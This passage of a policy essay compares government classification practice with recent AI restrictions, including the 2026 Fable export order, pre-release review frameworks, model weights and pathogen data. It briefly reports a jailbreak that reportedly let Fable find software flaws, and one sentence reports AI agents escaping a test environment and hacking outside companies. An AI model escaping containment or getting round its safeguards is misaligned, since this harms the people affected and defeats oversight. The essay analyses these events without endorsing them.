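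NSDD-189's survival shows that a government can keep a narrow rule on paper for decades, but not that scientists guard classified research better because the rest is open. The most relevant evidence is the Corson panel's judgment that open science accounted for little of the loss. If the panel was right, a narrow rule could leave most university research alone without giving up much protection.

### A break-even example

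This example uses invented numbers to show how a narrow rule could leave out some sensitive items and still protect more than a broad one. An agency has 100 sensitive items, all equally harmful if disclosed. A narrow rule covers 90 of them, and because employees respect the rule, they handle 95 percent of those carefully, which protects 85.5 items. A broad rule covers all 100 items along with a lot of harmless material, so employees respect it less. It protects more than the narrow rule only if they handle more than 85.5 percent of the sensitive items carefully.

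The ten omitted items may not be typical, however. If they account for 30 percent of the possible harm, the narrow rule covers the other 70 percent and prevents 95 percent of that, or 66.5 percent of the total. The broad rule then prevents more harm even if nearly a third of the handling is careless.

| Share of the harm in the ten omitted items | Careful handling the broad rule needs in order to win |
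|---|---|
| 2 percent | More than 93.1 percent |
| 10 percent | More than 85.5 percent |
| 30 percent | More than 66.5 percent |

In general, the threshold is the rate of careful handling under the narrow rule multiplied by the share of the harm that the narrow rule covers. When the harm is spread evenly, needless markings would have to reduce careful handling by 9.5 percentage points before the narrow rule protected better. There is no good evidence on whether they have so large an effect on cleared employees.

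Employees might also protect some items that no rule covers. If they protected half of the ten omitted items out of common sense, and the harm were spread evenly, the narrow rule would protect 90.5 items. The broad rule would need to protect more than that to do better.

An agency that could identify harmless material perfectly could stop classifying the family-day memoranda, still keep all 100 sensitive items secret, and benefit from even a tiny increase in respect. Supporters of narrow and broad rules therefore disagree partly about how well officials can tell harmless information from sensitive information.

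### The case for breadth

Officials may find this difficult because facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together. Suppose a military hospital appeals for blood donors, a bus company advertises for extra drivers near an airfield, and a base newsletter announces that the gym will close next Thursday. A foreign analyst who reads all three might work out when a unit is leaving. An official who saw only the notice about the gym would have no reason to withhold it.

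An official cannot check every combination of facts. Twenty facts can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and an adversary may already know other facts unknown to the official. Narath's group wanted authors to mark the parts of a document separately, but also told them to check the classification of the parts taken together.

In 1986 the government tried to act on this concern more widely. Officials feared that adversaries could assemble sensitive technical information from several unclassified databases, so they proposed a new category to restrict it. Many people objected to government control of commercial databases, and the government quickly dropped the plan.

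This reasoning can justify withholding almost anything. In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security classified an entire National Research Council study of how terrorists might attack the electric grid, although its authors believed it contained no restricted information. The department allowed publication in 2012, though Aftergood saw no significant change in the facts or in international security in between. That weakens the possible defense that a list of the grid's weaknesses is more dangerous than any one of them. An official who worries about combined facts should at least be able to say which secret they would reveal. It is also often enough to classify the compilation and leave its separate pieces open, because the compilation saves an adversary the work of finding and combining them.

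A second argument for broad classification is that releasing a real secret can do far more harm than classifying something needlessly. An official can remove a needless marking later, but cannot take back a bomb design once it is released. If one wrong release did as much harm as 10,000 needless markings, it would make sense to classify anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being sensitive. Narath's group accepted this argument for nuclear weapons and wanted classifiers to "err on the side of protection."

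It still recommended declassifying dozens of topics, because the same ratio does not apply to everything a weapons laboratory writes down. Wrongly releasing the details of a discontinued Army reactor program would probably do little harm. The argument from irreversible mistakes supports broad secrecy about a few extremely dangerous subjects and much less secrecy about others. The group also thought officials were too timid about releasing nuclear data because the law did not let the department reclassify it afterward. It wanted Congress to allow reclassification, although this is of little use once people have copied a document.

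### Proposals in 2026

Harper's proposals for the Knight First Amendment Institute would narrow secrecy mainly by law. She wants Congress to adopt the Moynihan Commission's requirement of a demonstrable need for classification, and a task force led by ISOO to define "damage to the national security" strictly. Senior leaders would face financial penalties if their agencies habitually overclassified. Agencies would count classification decisions by a common method, publish annual audits, and spend the equivalent of 10 percent of their classification costs on declassification. The National Archives could release records in its custody after 25 years without sending them back to the agencies that wrote them.

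The stricter definition and the penalties matter most for the argument about respect, since they would change the markings employees see every day. Releasing old records would mostly help historians and save on storage. Aftergood puts the cost of protecting classified information in government and industry at $12.6 billion for 2011, so cutting it by a tenth would have saved nearly $1.3 billion.

The mistakes with nuclear data count against giving the Archives full discretion, because they happened when reviewers released secrets that belonged to another department. Harper's plan would need reviewers who can recognize such secrets. An existing appeals panel reduces this risk by including officials from the main classifying agencies. According to Aftergood, it fully declassified 24 percent of the documents it considered from 1996 to 2011 and partly declassified another 40 percent. People appeal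 only when they think they have a chance, so these rates are weak evidence about classified documents in general. The panel was also handling only a few dozen cases a year, and Aftergood wanted it to take on more cases and more current ones.

The Pentagon's trial of automated marking is meant to make classification more accurate and consistent. Feinberg's memorandum of October 5, 2026 gave the Air Force 180 days to introduce a limited version. According to ExecutiveGov, the system will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions if the trial succeeds. Federal News Network reported in November that the department was rolling the system out.

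A single reference could remove the contradictions between guides, but both corrections and errors in it could reach everyone at once. Software that learned from officials' past markings would also reproduce their habits, including needless markings. To find out whether the trial narrows secrecy, the Pentagon would have to ask experts to judge a sample of the software's decisions without seeing how officials had marked the same material. It would also have to look at how people handle the documents afterwards to find out whether the trial improves protection.

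The Pentagon has requested power to withhold some Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), which would broaden secrecy rather than narrow it. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency* describes the proposed test. The information would have to be both CUI and "national security information," which the bill defines as information that would reveal vulnerabilities whose exploitation would probably cause significant disruption or damage. The secretary of defense would also have to determine in writing that the harm from disclosure outweighs the public interest. State and local governments would have to withhold the information too, even if their own laws required its release.

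The Reporters Committee is campaigning against the bill, but its objection is strong. On paper, the test is narrower than the CUI label alone, and it includes the kind of weighing that the Moynihan Commission wanted for classification. But the same secretary could designate information as both CUI and national security information, and would also do the weighing. Under the classification order, officials may not use secrecy to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment, and they are expected to declassify information eventually. The Reporters Committee found neither limit in the bill.

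The Pentagon could argue that some unclassified records describe real weaknesses, and that classifying them would keep them from contractors and local police who need them but have no clearances. The Energy Department made the same argument for its label, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. Narath's group accepted that argument for security measures at nuclear sites but estimated that the department could remove the label from 80 percent of the documents that carried it. The group also warned against relying on such labels to stop a determined adversary, because a subcontractor's foreign employees could see the information in order to bid for government work. A power to refuse public requests would keep records from reporters but not from those employees.

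## How people have responded to AI restrictions so far

Restrictions on AI models are much newer than classification, and most have applied to a few companies rather than to millions of cleared employees. Critics have found that some restrictions cover things that need no protection, that some are imposed on people who do not know what harm they should prevent, and that some are not available for the public to read. A government can fix any one of these faults without fixing the other two.

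### Three early restrictions

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, then released progressively larger versions until the full one came out in November. Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated. The restriction applied only to OpenAI's own copy, so others could make it pointless by building an equivalent model. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published a model of the same size that they had built to match the full GPT-2.

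In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, announced a much broader policy. Its researchers would keep most new results private unless the institute decided to release them, because some results might help other people build dangerous systems sooner. This made secrecy the default, like the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons. But the researchers had chosen to work there and presumably shared the institute's fears, so even perfect compliance would reveal little about how people would respond to a similar rule from a government.

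The first US export control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, was never enforced. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with advanced chips but also required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful models, unless their developers had published them. In May the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so companies never had to decide whether to respect it. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and anyone who read only the regulations during that time would have thought the control was still in force. The department formally rescinded the rule, including the control on weights, on November 19, 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

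### The June 2026 export order

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave its new Mythos model only to selected partners because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. By early June the company was extending access from roughly 50 organizations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). It then released Fable 5, a version of the latest Mythos model for the general public with safeguards against misuse. When a customer asks Fable certain questions about cybersecurity or biology, a different model answers. Anthropic admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

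On June 12, Anthropic received a private letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5 without the government's permission. The letter made no exception for Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone. Businesses that sell access over the internet seldom know their customers' citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls to check citizenship.

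Officials gave no specific reason in the letter, and the reasons reported later differed. Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that a trusted partner of the government, which CNN learned was Amazon, had found what it said was a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that supposedly gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. A senior official told Fox Business that the controls resulted from Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable (Edward Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The government had good reason to act within hours and keep the details quiet if the jailbreak was as bad as Amazon thought, but recklessness in responding to a minor one would hardly justify withdrawing a product.

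Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. It said officials had described the jailbreak only verbally, and that it consisted of asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix the flaws. In the demonstration the company said it saw, Fable found a few simple, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders could not check its account because neither side had published the evidence. The company conceded that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a much more general one eventually.

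The order was also poorly matched to the apparent reason for it. A jailbreak works as well for a criminal in Ohio as for one abroad, so a ban on foreign nationals would have left part of the danger in place while shutting out harmless foreign customers and any foreign engineers working on the safeguards. The order dealt with domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not carry it out without cutting off everyone. Officials may have chosen an export control because they already had the power to issue one, though *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reported doubts about whether the law allows the government to regulate access to models in this way. Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

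Anthropic complied with the restrictions while it negotiated. The blogger thezvi reports in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions and all of its own employees. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and customers began regaining access to Fable the next day, 19 days after losing it. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for later models.

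The order may have been reversed so quickly because it was too broad to last, since it cut off a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Or it may have achieved its purpose, if officials mainly wanted to make a company they distrusted take their concerns more seriously. Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, which supports the second explanation. But the promises he described are too general to show whether Fable was harder to jailbreak in July than in June.

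### A voluntary review

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. On June 26 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked the company to offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first to selected partners the administration had approved. Gold reports that the White House made the request because of the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI agreed, but said it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default." The limited release lasted about two weeks, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

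Officials were still working out a regular procedure for such cases. On June 2 President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design one. Under the order, a developer may submit a model for a classified test of its hacking ability. If the director of the National Security Agency then designates it a "covered frontier model," the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. Mondaq notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing them. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) points out that the order explicitly forbids reading any of this as mandatory licensing.

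The companies had welcomed the order. Anthropic called it "an important step," according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, and OpenAI asked the government to make testing of the most powerful models compulsory. The Decoder suspected that OpenAI had commercial motives as well as genuine safety concerns, because large companies can afford reviews more easily than small ones. Both companies had already agreed in 2024 to let a government center test their models before release.

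Other people doubted that the review would be voluntary. When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, predicted that it would amount to compulsory approval of new models. On June 26, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the Fable ban and the limits on GPT-5.6 had proved him right. The Fable ban did not come from the executive order, but OpenAI had seen from two weeks of it what a company might lose by annoying the government. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, worried that officials could use their say over partners against companies they disliked, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute.

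### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the AI framework by its August 1 deadline, then declined to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the text was expected to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risks, intellectual property and nondisclosure, and that the executive order did not require anyone to release it. Only companies that might take part would see it. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them.

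In early September, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the secret AI review framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions, and that the coalition argued secrecy favored the biggest companies while everyone else had to work without knowing the rules. A small developer would not know, for example, whether a model it was training would need a review.

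There is a case for keeping parts of the framework secret. If officials published the exact test for dangerous hacking ability, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and adversaries would learn which abilities worried the government most. A columnist for Semafor agreed that a secret process does not inspire confidence, but thought its real use was to give the government a head start on new hacking tools and defenses, which it would want to keep private anyway. De Mooy, a critic of the framework, accepts the principle of a review and the classification of some technical detail. She objects to secrecy about who must submit a model, how long a review can last and what a developer can do about a wrong decision.

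The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on August 7 and sued four agencies for it on September 1. Allen (2026) argued for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials had retaliated against AI companies and so had not earned "blind trust." Arthur Rothrock, the head of a small company that makes AI software for lawyers, backed the suit in a sworn statement, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026). Businesses like his can lose a product overnight if the government restricts a model they depend on, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

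The White House science office first released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On October 30 the government said that it had found 30 more records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the official list:

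| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order that discusses legal authority, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

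The government has a reasonable basis for withholding the partners' names, which it said came from confidential customer lists. That would not justify withholding the criteria for choosing partners, since a rule such as "operators of power grids qualify" does not identify anyone.

The national security claim for the framework is more doubtful. On August 3 The Next Web reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. The exemption the government cited in October applies only to properly classified information. Perhaps The Next Web was wrong, or the framework contains classified passages, or someone classified it after people started asking for it. The government also wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, which matches neither the test for Secret ("serious damage") nor the one for Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage").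 This may just be loose drafting, but a reader of the letter could not tell which level the government meant.

By late November the framework was still voluntary, and bills in Congress that would require reviews or audits had not become law, according to Tam's *United States*. That month, a White House task force discussed testing models under the June order and recommended easing companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents so that they would report them, according to Bloomberg's account in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. A month earlier, the same task force had warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report.

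### Too broad, unexplained or unpublished

Critics often complained of secrecy in general, but the faults of these restrictions differ.

| Restriction | Too broad? | Unexplained? | Unpublished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export order | Yes, in effect, because it shut out Americans too | Largely. Officials gave partial reasons later | Yes, but Anthropic announced its terms the same day |
| Limit on GPT-5.6 | Unclear. It covered one model for about two weeks | Mostly. The reason was "advanced capabilities" | Yes, but OpenAI announced it |
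| Review framework | Nobody outside can judge | In part. The general purpose is public | Yes |
| November rule on chips | Arguably, since some of its licenses apply worldwide | No | No |

The Commerce Department's November rule, which replaced the AI Diffusion Rule, restricts hardware rather than models, but it makes a useful comparison. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that officials said the rule was meant to stop buyers from getting around existing chip restrictions by renting computers abroad, and that they allowed 60 days for public comments. A data center operator that thinks the rule is far too broad can still work out whether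 it needs a license and argue with the government's reasoning.

Publishing the June order would have made little difference, because within hours Anthropic had revealed what it covered and customers could see that the models were gone. Customers still did not know what the government feared, and they could not use Fable. A fuller explanation might have helped more, because convincing evidence of a dangerous jailbreak would have given people a reason to tolerate the shutdown for a few weeks. The explanation could also have weakened the government's case if the evidence was as thin as Anthropic claimed.

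The framework may be quite narrow. Semafor cites a Politico report that the review would cover only the top models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones. If so, most developers have no reason to worry about it, and the government has made the rule look much broader than it is by keeping the text secret.

### Complying, lobbying and leaking

Official reviewers of classification predicted that people who stopped respecting the rules would leak secrets and handle them carelessly. Anthropic and OpenAI instead complied with the government's restrictions while complaining in public and lobbying for better terms, and the government gave way within weeks.

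Anthropic's compliance is poor evidence that it thought the rules legitimate. It runs its models on computers it controls or rents, and the government would have known the same evening if it had left the models switched on. An employee with a clearance who hints at a secret over dinner is much less likely to be caught. Anthropic also had less reason to break the rules because it had a better chance of getting them changed. Its co-founder Tom Brown could discuss the order with the commerce secretary, while an analyst who finds a marking silly can at best file a challenge.

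Anthropic's comments on the order are more informative than its compliance. The company called the directive legal and obeyed it. It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." OpenAI also objected to the process. These responses fit Tom Tyler's emphasis on fair procedures. But the companies also had money at stake, and they may have focused on procedure because it sounds better than complaining about lost sales.

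Some information leaked. "People familiar with the matter" told Politico about the framework's scope, thezvi published the first page of Lutnick's June 26 letter without the list of approved institutions, and Bloomberg saw his June 30 letter. Any of these leaks could have come from a company or an official who wanted the story out, with or without permission. They look like ordinary Washington leaks, and they revealed the terms of the restrictions rather than anything a hacker could use.

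Outsiders have been more willing to evade restrictions, but the restrictions they evaded were Anthropic's own. Some people who jailbreak Fable may have found its safeguards too broad, though there are no figures on their motives. According to thezvi, Anthropic has also accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data for its own models. If the accusation is true, Alibaba had a commercial motive and would presumably have done the same under a narrower rule.

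The lawsuits did not test the June order either. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over being labeled a supply-chain risk, and Protect Democracy sued to see the framework, not to stop the reviews. Ball hoped someone would bring a First Amendment case arguing that making and using AI models is a form of expression. The government lifted the June order after 18 days, which left little time for a court to decide whether it was lawful.

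## How broad an AI restriction can be and stay credible

The June 2026 export order ended too soon to show how people would respond to a lasting restriction. Other proposed AI restrictions would last for years and bind thousands of researchers, many of whom could break them with little risk of being caught.

### Six tests

The history of classification suggests six tests for a rule that people are supposed to obey when nobody is watching:

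1. The people bound by the rule can learn what harm it prevents. The staff who classified briefing slides out of habit could not have told them.
2. They can tell what it covers. At one agency that ISOO inspected, employees did not know that a classification guide existed.
3. The information is not already public, and others are not about to discover it.
4. The restriction ends on a set date unless someone reviews and renews it.
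5. Someone other than the official who imposed it can hear an appeal.
6. People can follow it and still do their work.

Nobody has shown that people comply more carefully with rules that pass these tests. The tests rest mainly on the better-supported finding that people disobey rules they consider pointless. A restriction that fails several tests can still be worth having if the danger is great and officials can enforce it without much cooperation.

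A restriction can pass the second test without revealing secrets. De Mooy points out that American export rules for encryption published the key lengths at which controls applied, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She wants similar public thresholds for reviewing AI models. Under her proposal, if officials did not finish a review in time, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

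*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, a research organization, sets different conditions. It favors policies that target only AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and avoid creating new agencies that someone could easily misuse. The policies should also cost little if the danger never arrives, and should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. Classification rules seldom have to meet that last condition, because an American agency does not lose customers to a less secretive one.

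The table applies five of the tests to possible restrictions, from narrowest to broadest. It leaves out appeals, which lawmakers could add to any of the restrictions.

| Restriction | Explainable harm | Clear coverage | Hard to rediscover | End point | Bearable burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own model weights | Yes | Yes | For some months | When open models catch up | Yes |
| Details of a software flaw | Yes | Yes | For some months at most | When users have installed a fix | Yes |
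| New pathogen data | Yes, at the higher levels | Not yet | Often | None, but regular review | Only with public money |
| Advances in algorithms | Disputed | In part | Seldom | Distant and uncertain | Not for many researchers |
| All frontier AI research | Not for most of it | No | No | None | No |

### Model weights

A company that guards its own model weights restricts one identifiable file, and most of its employees can work without a copy. The harm from a leak is also easy to explain, since people who can retrain a model can remove its safeguards, as Leicht observes in *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI.

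Nobody will rediscover a model's exact weights, but a competitor can build an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index of general ability. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scores 153.5. The scores' error ranges overlap, so the comparison is rough.

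How far open models lag depends on what the tests measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for hacking ability in October 2026. Public tests may also understate the lag, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, which compares public and private tests. If that correction applied fully to Epoch's general estimate of four months, the lag would be nearly eight months.

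On these figures, a thief who failed to steal a leading model in January could expect to download one about as good by September at the latest. Guarding the weights would still be worthwhile if people used those months to fix the software the model could attack. But the Moynihan Commission's proposed ten-year limit on classification would last 15 to 30 times as long as the lead those weights provide.

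Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025, and it might widen further if governments stopped open developers from learning from closed models. Leicht thinks governments could keep control of AI for a long time by using the most advanced models to monitor chips and police everyone else's development. A restriction on capability might then matter for years, but it would cover far more than one company's file.

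A ban on publishing weights would also be much broader, since it would bind developers who want to share their models and affect everyone who builds on them. Willison (2026) describes an industry letter that defended open-weight models as part of the open-source tradition. Anthropic did not sign it, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote three days later that the company had never advocated a ban. Such a ban would be hardest to justify for models no more capable than those already available, and Epoch's figures suggest that this will be true of today's leading models within a year.

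### Software flaws found by models

Suppose a model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use. If the model's developer publishes the details before there is a fix, attackers can use them, so any engineer will understand a rule that makes the developer wait. The rule covers one flaw and can end when hospitals have had time to install the fix. Security researchers already temporarily withhold details of many flaws for this reason, so the rule would change little for them.

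However, other models may find the same flaw. If Epoch's estimate for hacking holds, within about seven months anyone could download a model as skilled as the one that found the flaw, and a rival company might have one sooner. After that, secrecy would mostly keep the hospitals from learning about the flaw. A deadline of a few months would press the software's maker to act while secrecy still helped.

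The restriction would lose credibility if the government kept the software flaw secret to use against its enemies. Employees who knew about the flaw would see that their silence was leaving hospitals exposed. A ban on all research into how models find flaws would be even harder to defend, because the people who repair software need the same methods.

### Pathogen data

Biologists would have to give up more. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, graded by what an AI model could learn from the data.

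| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or avoid detection | For accredited users |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease and resist treatment | With approval for each use |
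| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known ones | After screening in advance |

The vast majority of biological data would stay at level 0, and the rules would apply only to newly created data. At levels 3 and 4, scientists would generally run their code on a secure system instead of downloading the data.

There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model then did poorly on tasks about human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later trained it further on viruses that infect people, and it got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. These results support limits on data, but they also mean that anyone who has the data can undo a developer's precaution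 by training the model on it.

*Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt such limits would do much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences alone. Many such sequences are already public, so restrictions at level 1 would add little protection, and they would affect many virologists. Restrictions at levels 3 and 4 are easier to defend, because those levels include laboratory measurements that take money and expertise to repeat.

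The proposal handles appeals and review well. Committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and scientists find their decisions difficult or impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues would guarantee a timeline for decisions and an appeal to a neutral body. An independent Pathogen Data Board would revise the rules regularly, and Congress would pay for a secure computing platform so that small laboratories could comply.

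The levels themselves are less clear. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize existing policies that ask scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, but their own definitions use the same phrase for what a model could learn from data. They call these definitions preliminary and want the Board to replace them with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Without such a list, committees would have much the same incentive as government classifiers to choose too high a level.

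The burden could be worst in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how the levels might have worked in early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome on January 10, and vaccine companies were using structural and laboratory studies of the virus before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Many of those studies might have fallen under level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during outbreaks, but a panel would first have had to recognize how serious this outbreak was. An automatic exception might avoid that delay, but it would release data when the reasons to restrict it were strongest.

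More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on a narrow band of data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Some of them would presumably have to follow the rules, so their support is better evidence of legitimacy than the general public's would be. Narrow limits on data could also make broader restrictions unnecessary, because there would be less reason to stop developers from publishing a model's weights if people could not get the data to retrain it for dangerous work.

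### The case for restricting general methods

A list of dangerous data protects people only from dangers foreseen when it was written. A general method for making AI more capable might not be on any such list and still lead to a system that nobody can control.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop anyone, possibly for decades, from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The draft agreement would prohibit training a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval above 10²².

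Scher and colleagues expect limits on computing to fail if research continues, because better algorithms have cut the number of operations needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen high-end chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do that in about a week, and the draft would let people keep that many outside monitored facilities. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress.

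The draft therefore restricts research on making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, on training methods that could escape monitoring, and on better AI chips. An international office would sort this research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and prohibited work, which nobody would be allowed to carry out, fund, teach or publish. Specialized research, such as work on medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

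If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, a narrower rule would fail however much people respected it, because most of the harm would come from items it omits.

Researchers would still be hard to persuade. The predicted harm would come from systems that do not exist yet, and experts disagree about it, although Scher and colleagues note that many put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. The rule would also be unclear in fairly ordinary cases. Suppose a hospital researcher finds a way to train a tumor-detection model with half the computing power, and her method works equally well on general-purpose models. The draft exempts her purpose but perhaps not her method. She could ask the international office to clarify or move the boundary, but its officials would be reviewing a boundary they had drawn themselves.

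Researchers could not expect the restrictions to expire soon. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them after conditions such as years of success in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Meanwhile, many researchers would have to change fields. Governments could help by paying them, as an international center did in the 1990s when it employed former Soviet weapons scientists on peaceful projects.

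Fist and colleagues favor a narrower approach. They would set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous, and give companies that crossed one an incentive to shift resources from their riskiest research to safer work. They do not think general technical knowledge is worth hiding, because most leading American and Chinese companies probably have it already. They would rather companies published more of it, as OpenAI did when it described GPT-3 in detail in 2020. They make an exception for breakthroughs that companies outside the United States have not matched. Keeping one secret could make sense until competitors caught up, but the company that held it might not know when they had.

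### "Pacing the Frontier"

Researchers who share the fear of losing control of AI may accept wide limits. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier," which employees of leading AI companies published on July 28, 2026, is some evidence of this. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the number of signatories the next day, and Willison soon afterwards put it at 1,324. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, so the signatories would equal about a quarter of them if all were researchers, though some probably were not.

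The signatories of the open letter quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were asking for slower development if it became necessary, not for secrecy. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* emphasizes that they did not call for an immediate pause and do not all agree with one another.

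Signing committed nobody to obey anything, yet some people still did not want to sign publicly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, records 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. A researcher who wants every company to slow down together might still reject a rule that restrained her while a rival carried on.

Opinions may also depend on recent events. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach rattled OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who later said society might need more time to prepare for some new capabilities. An incident like this makes a harm much easier to explain to researchers, but support for restrictions could fade if nothing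 similar happened for a few years.

More than 50,000 people signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. That is a much wider limit, but most of the signatories presumably did not build AI and had little to give up. The biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 are a better comparison because they limited their own work. They agreed to rule out certain experiments with recombinant DNA, including some with genes from highly dangerous organisms, but did not restrict the whole field.

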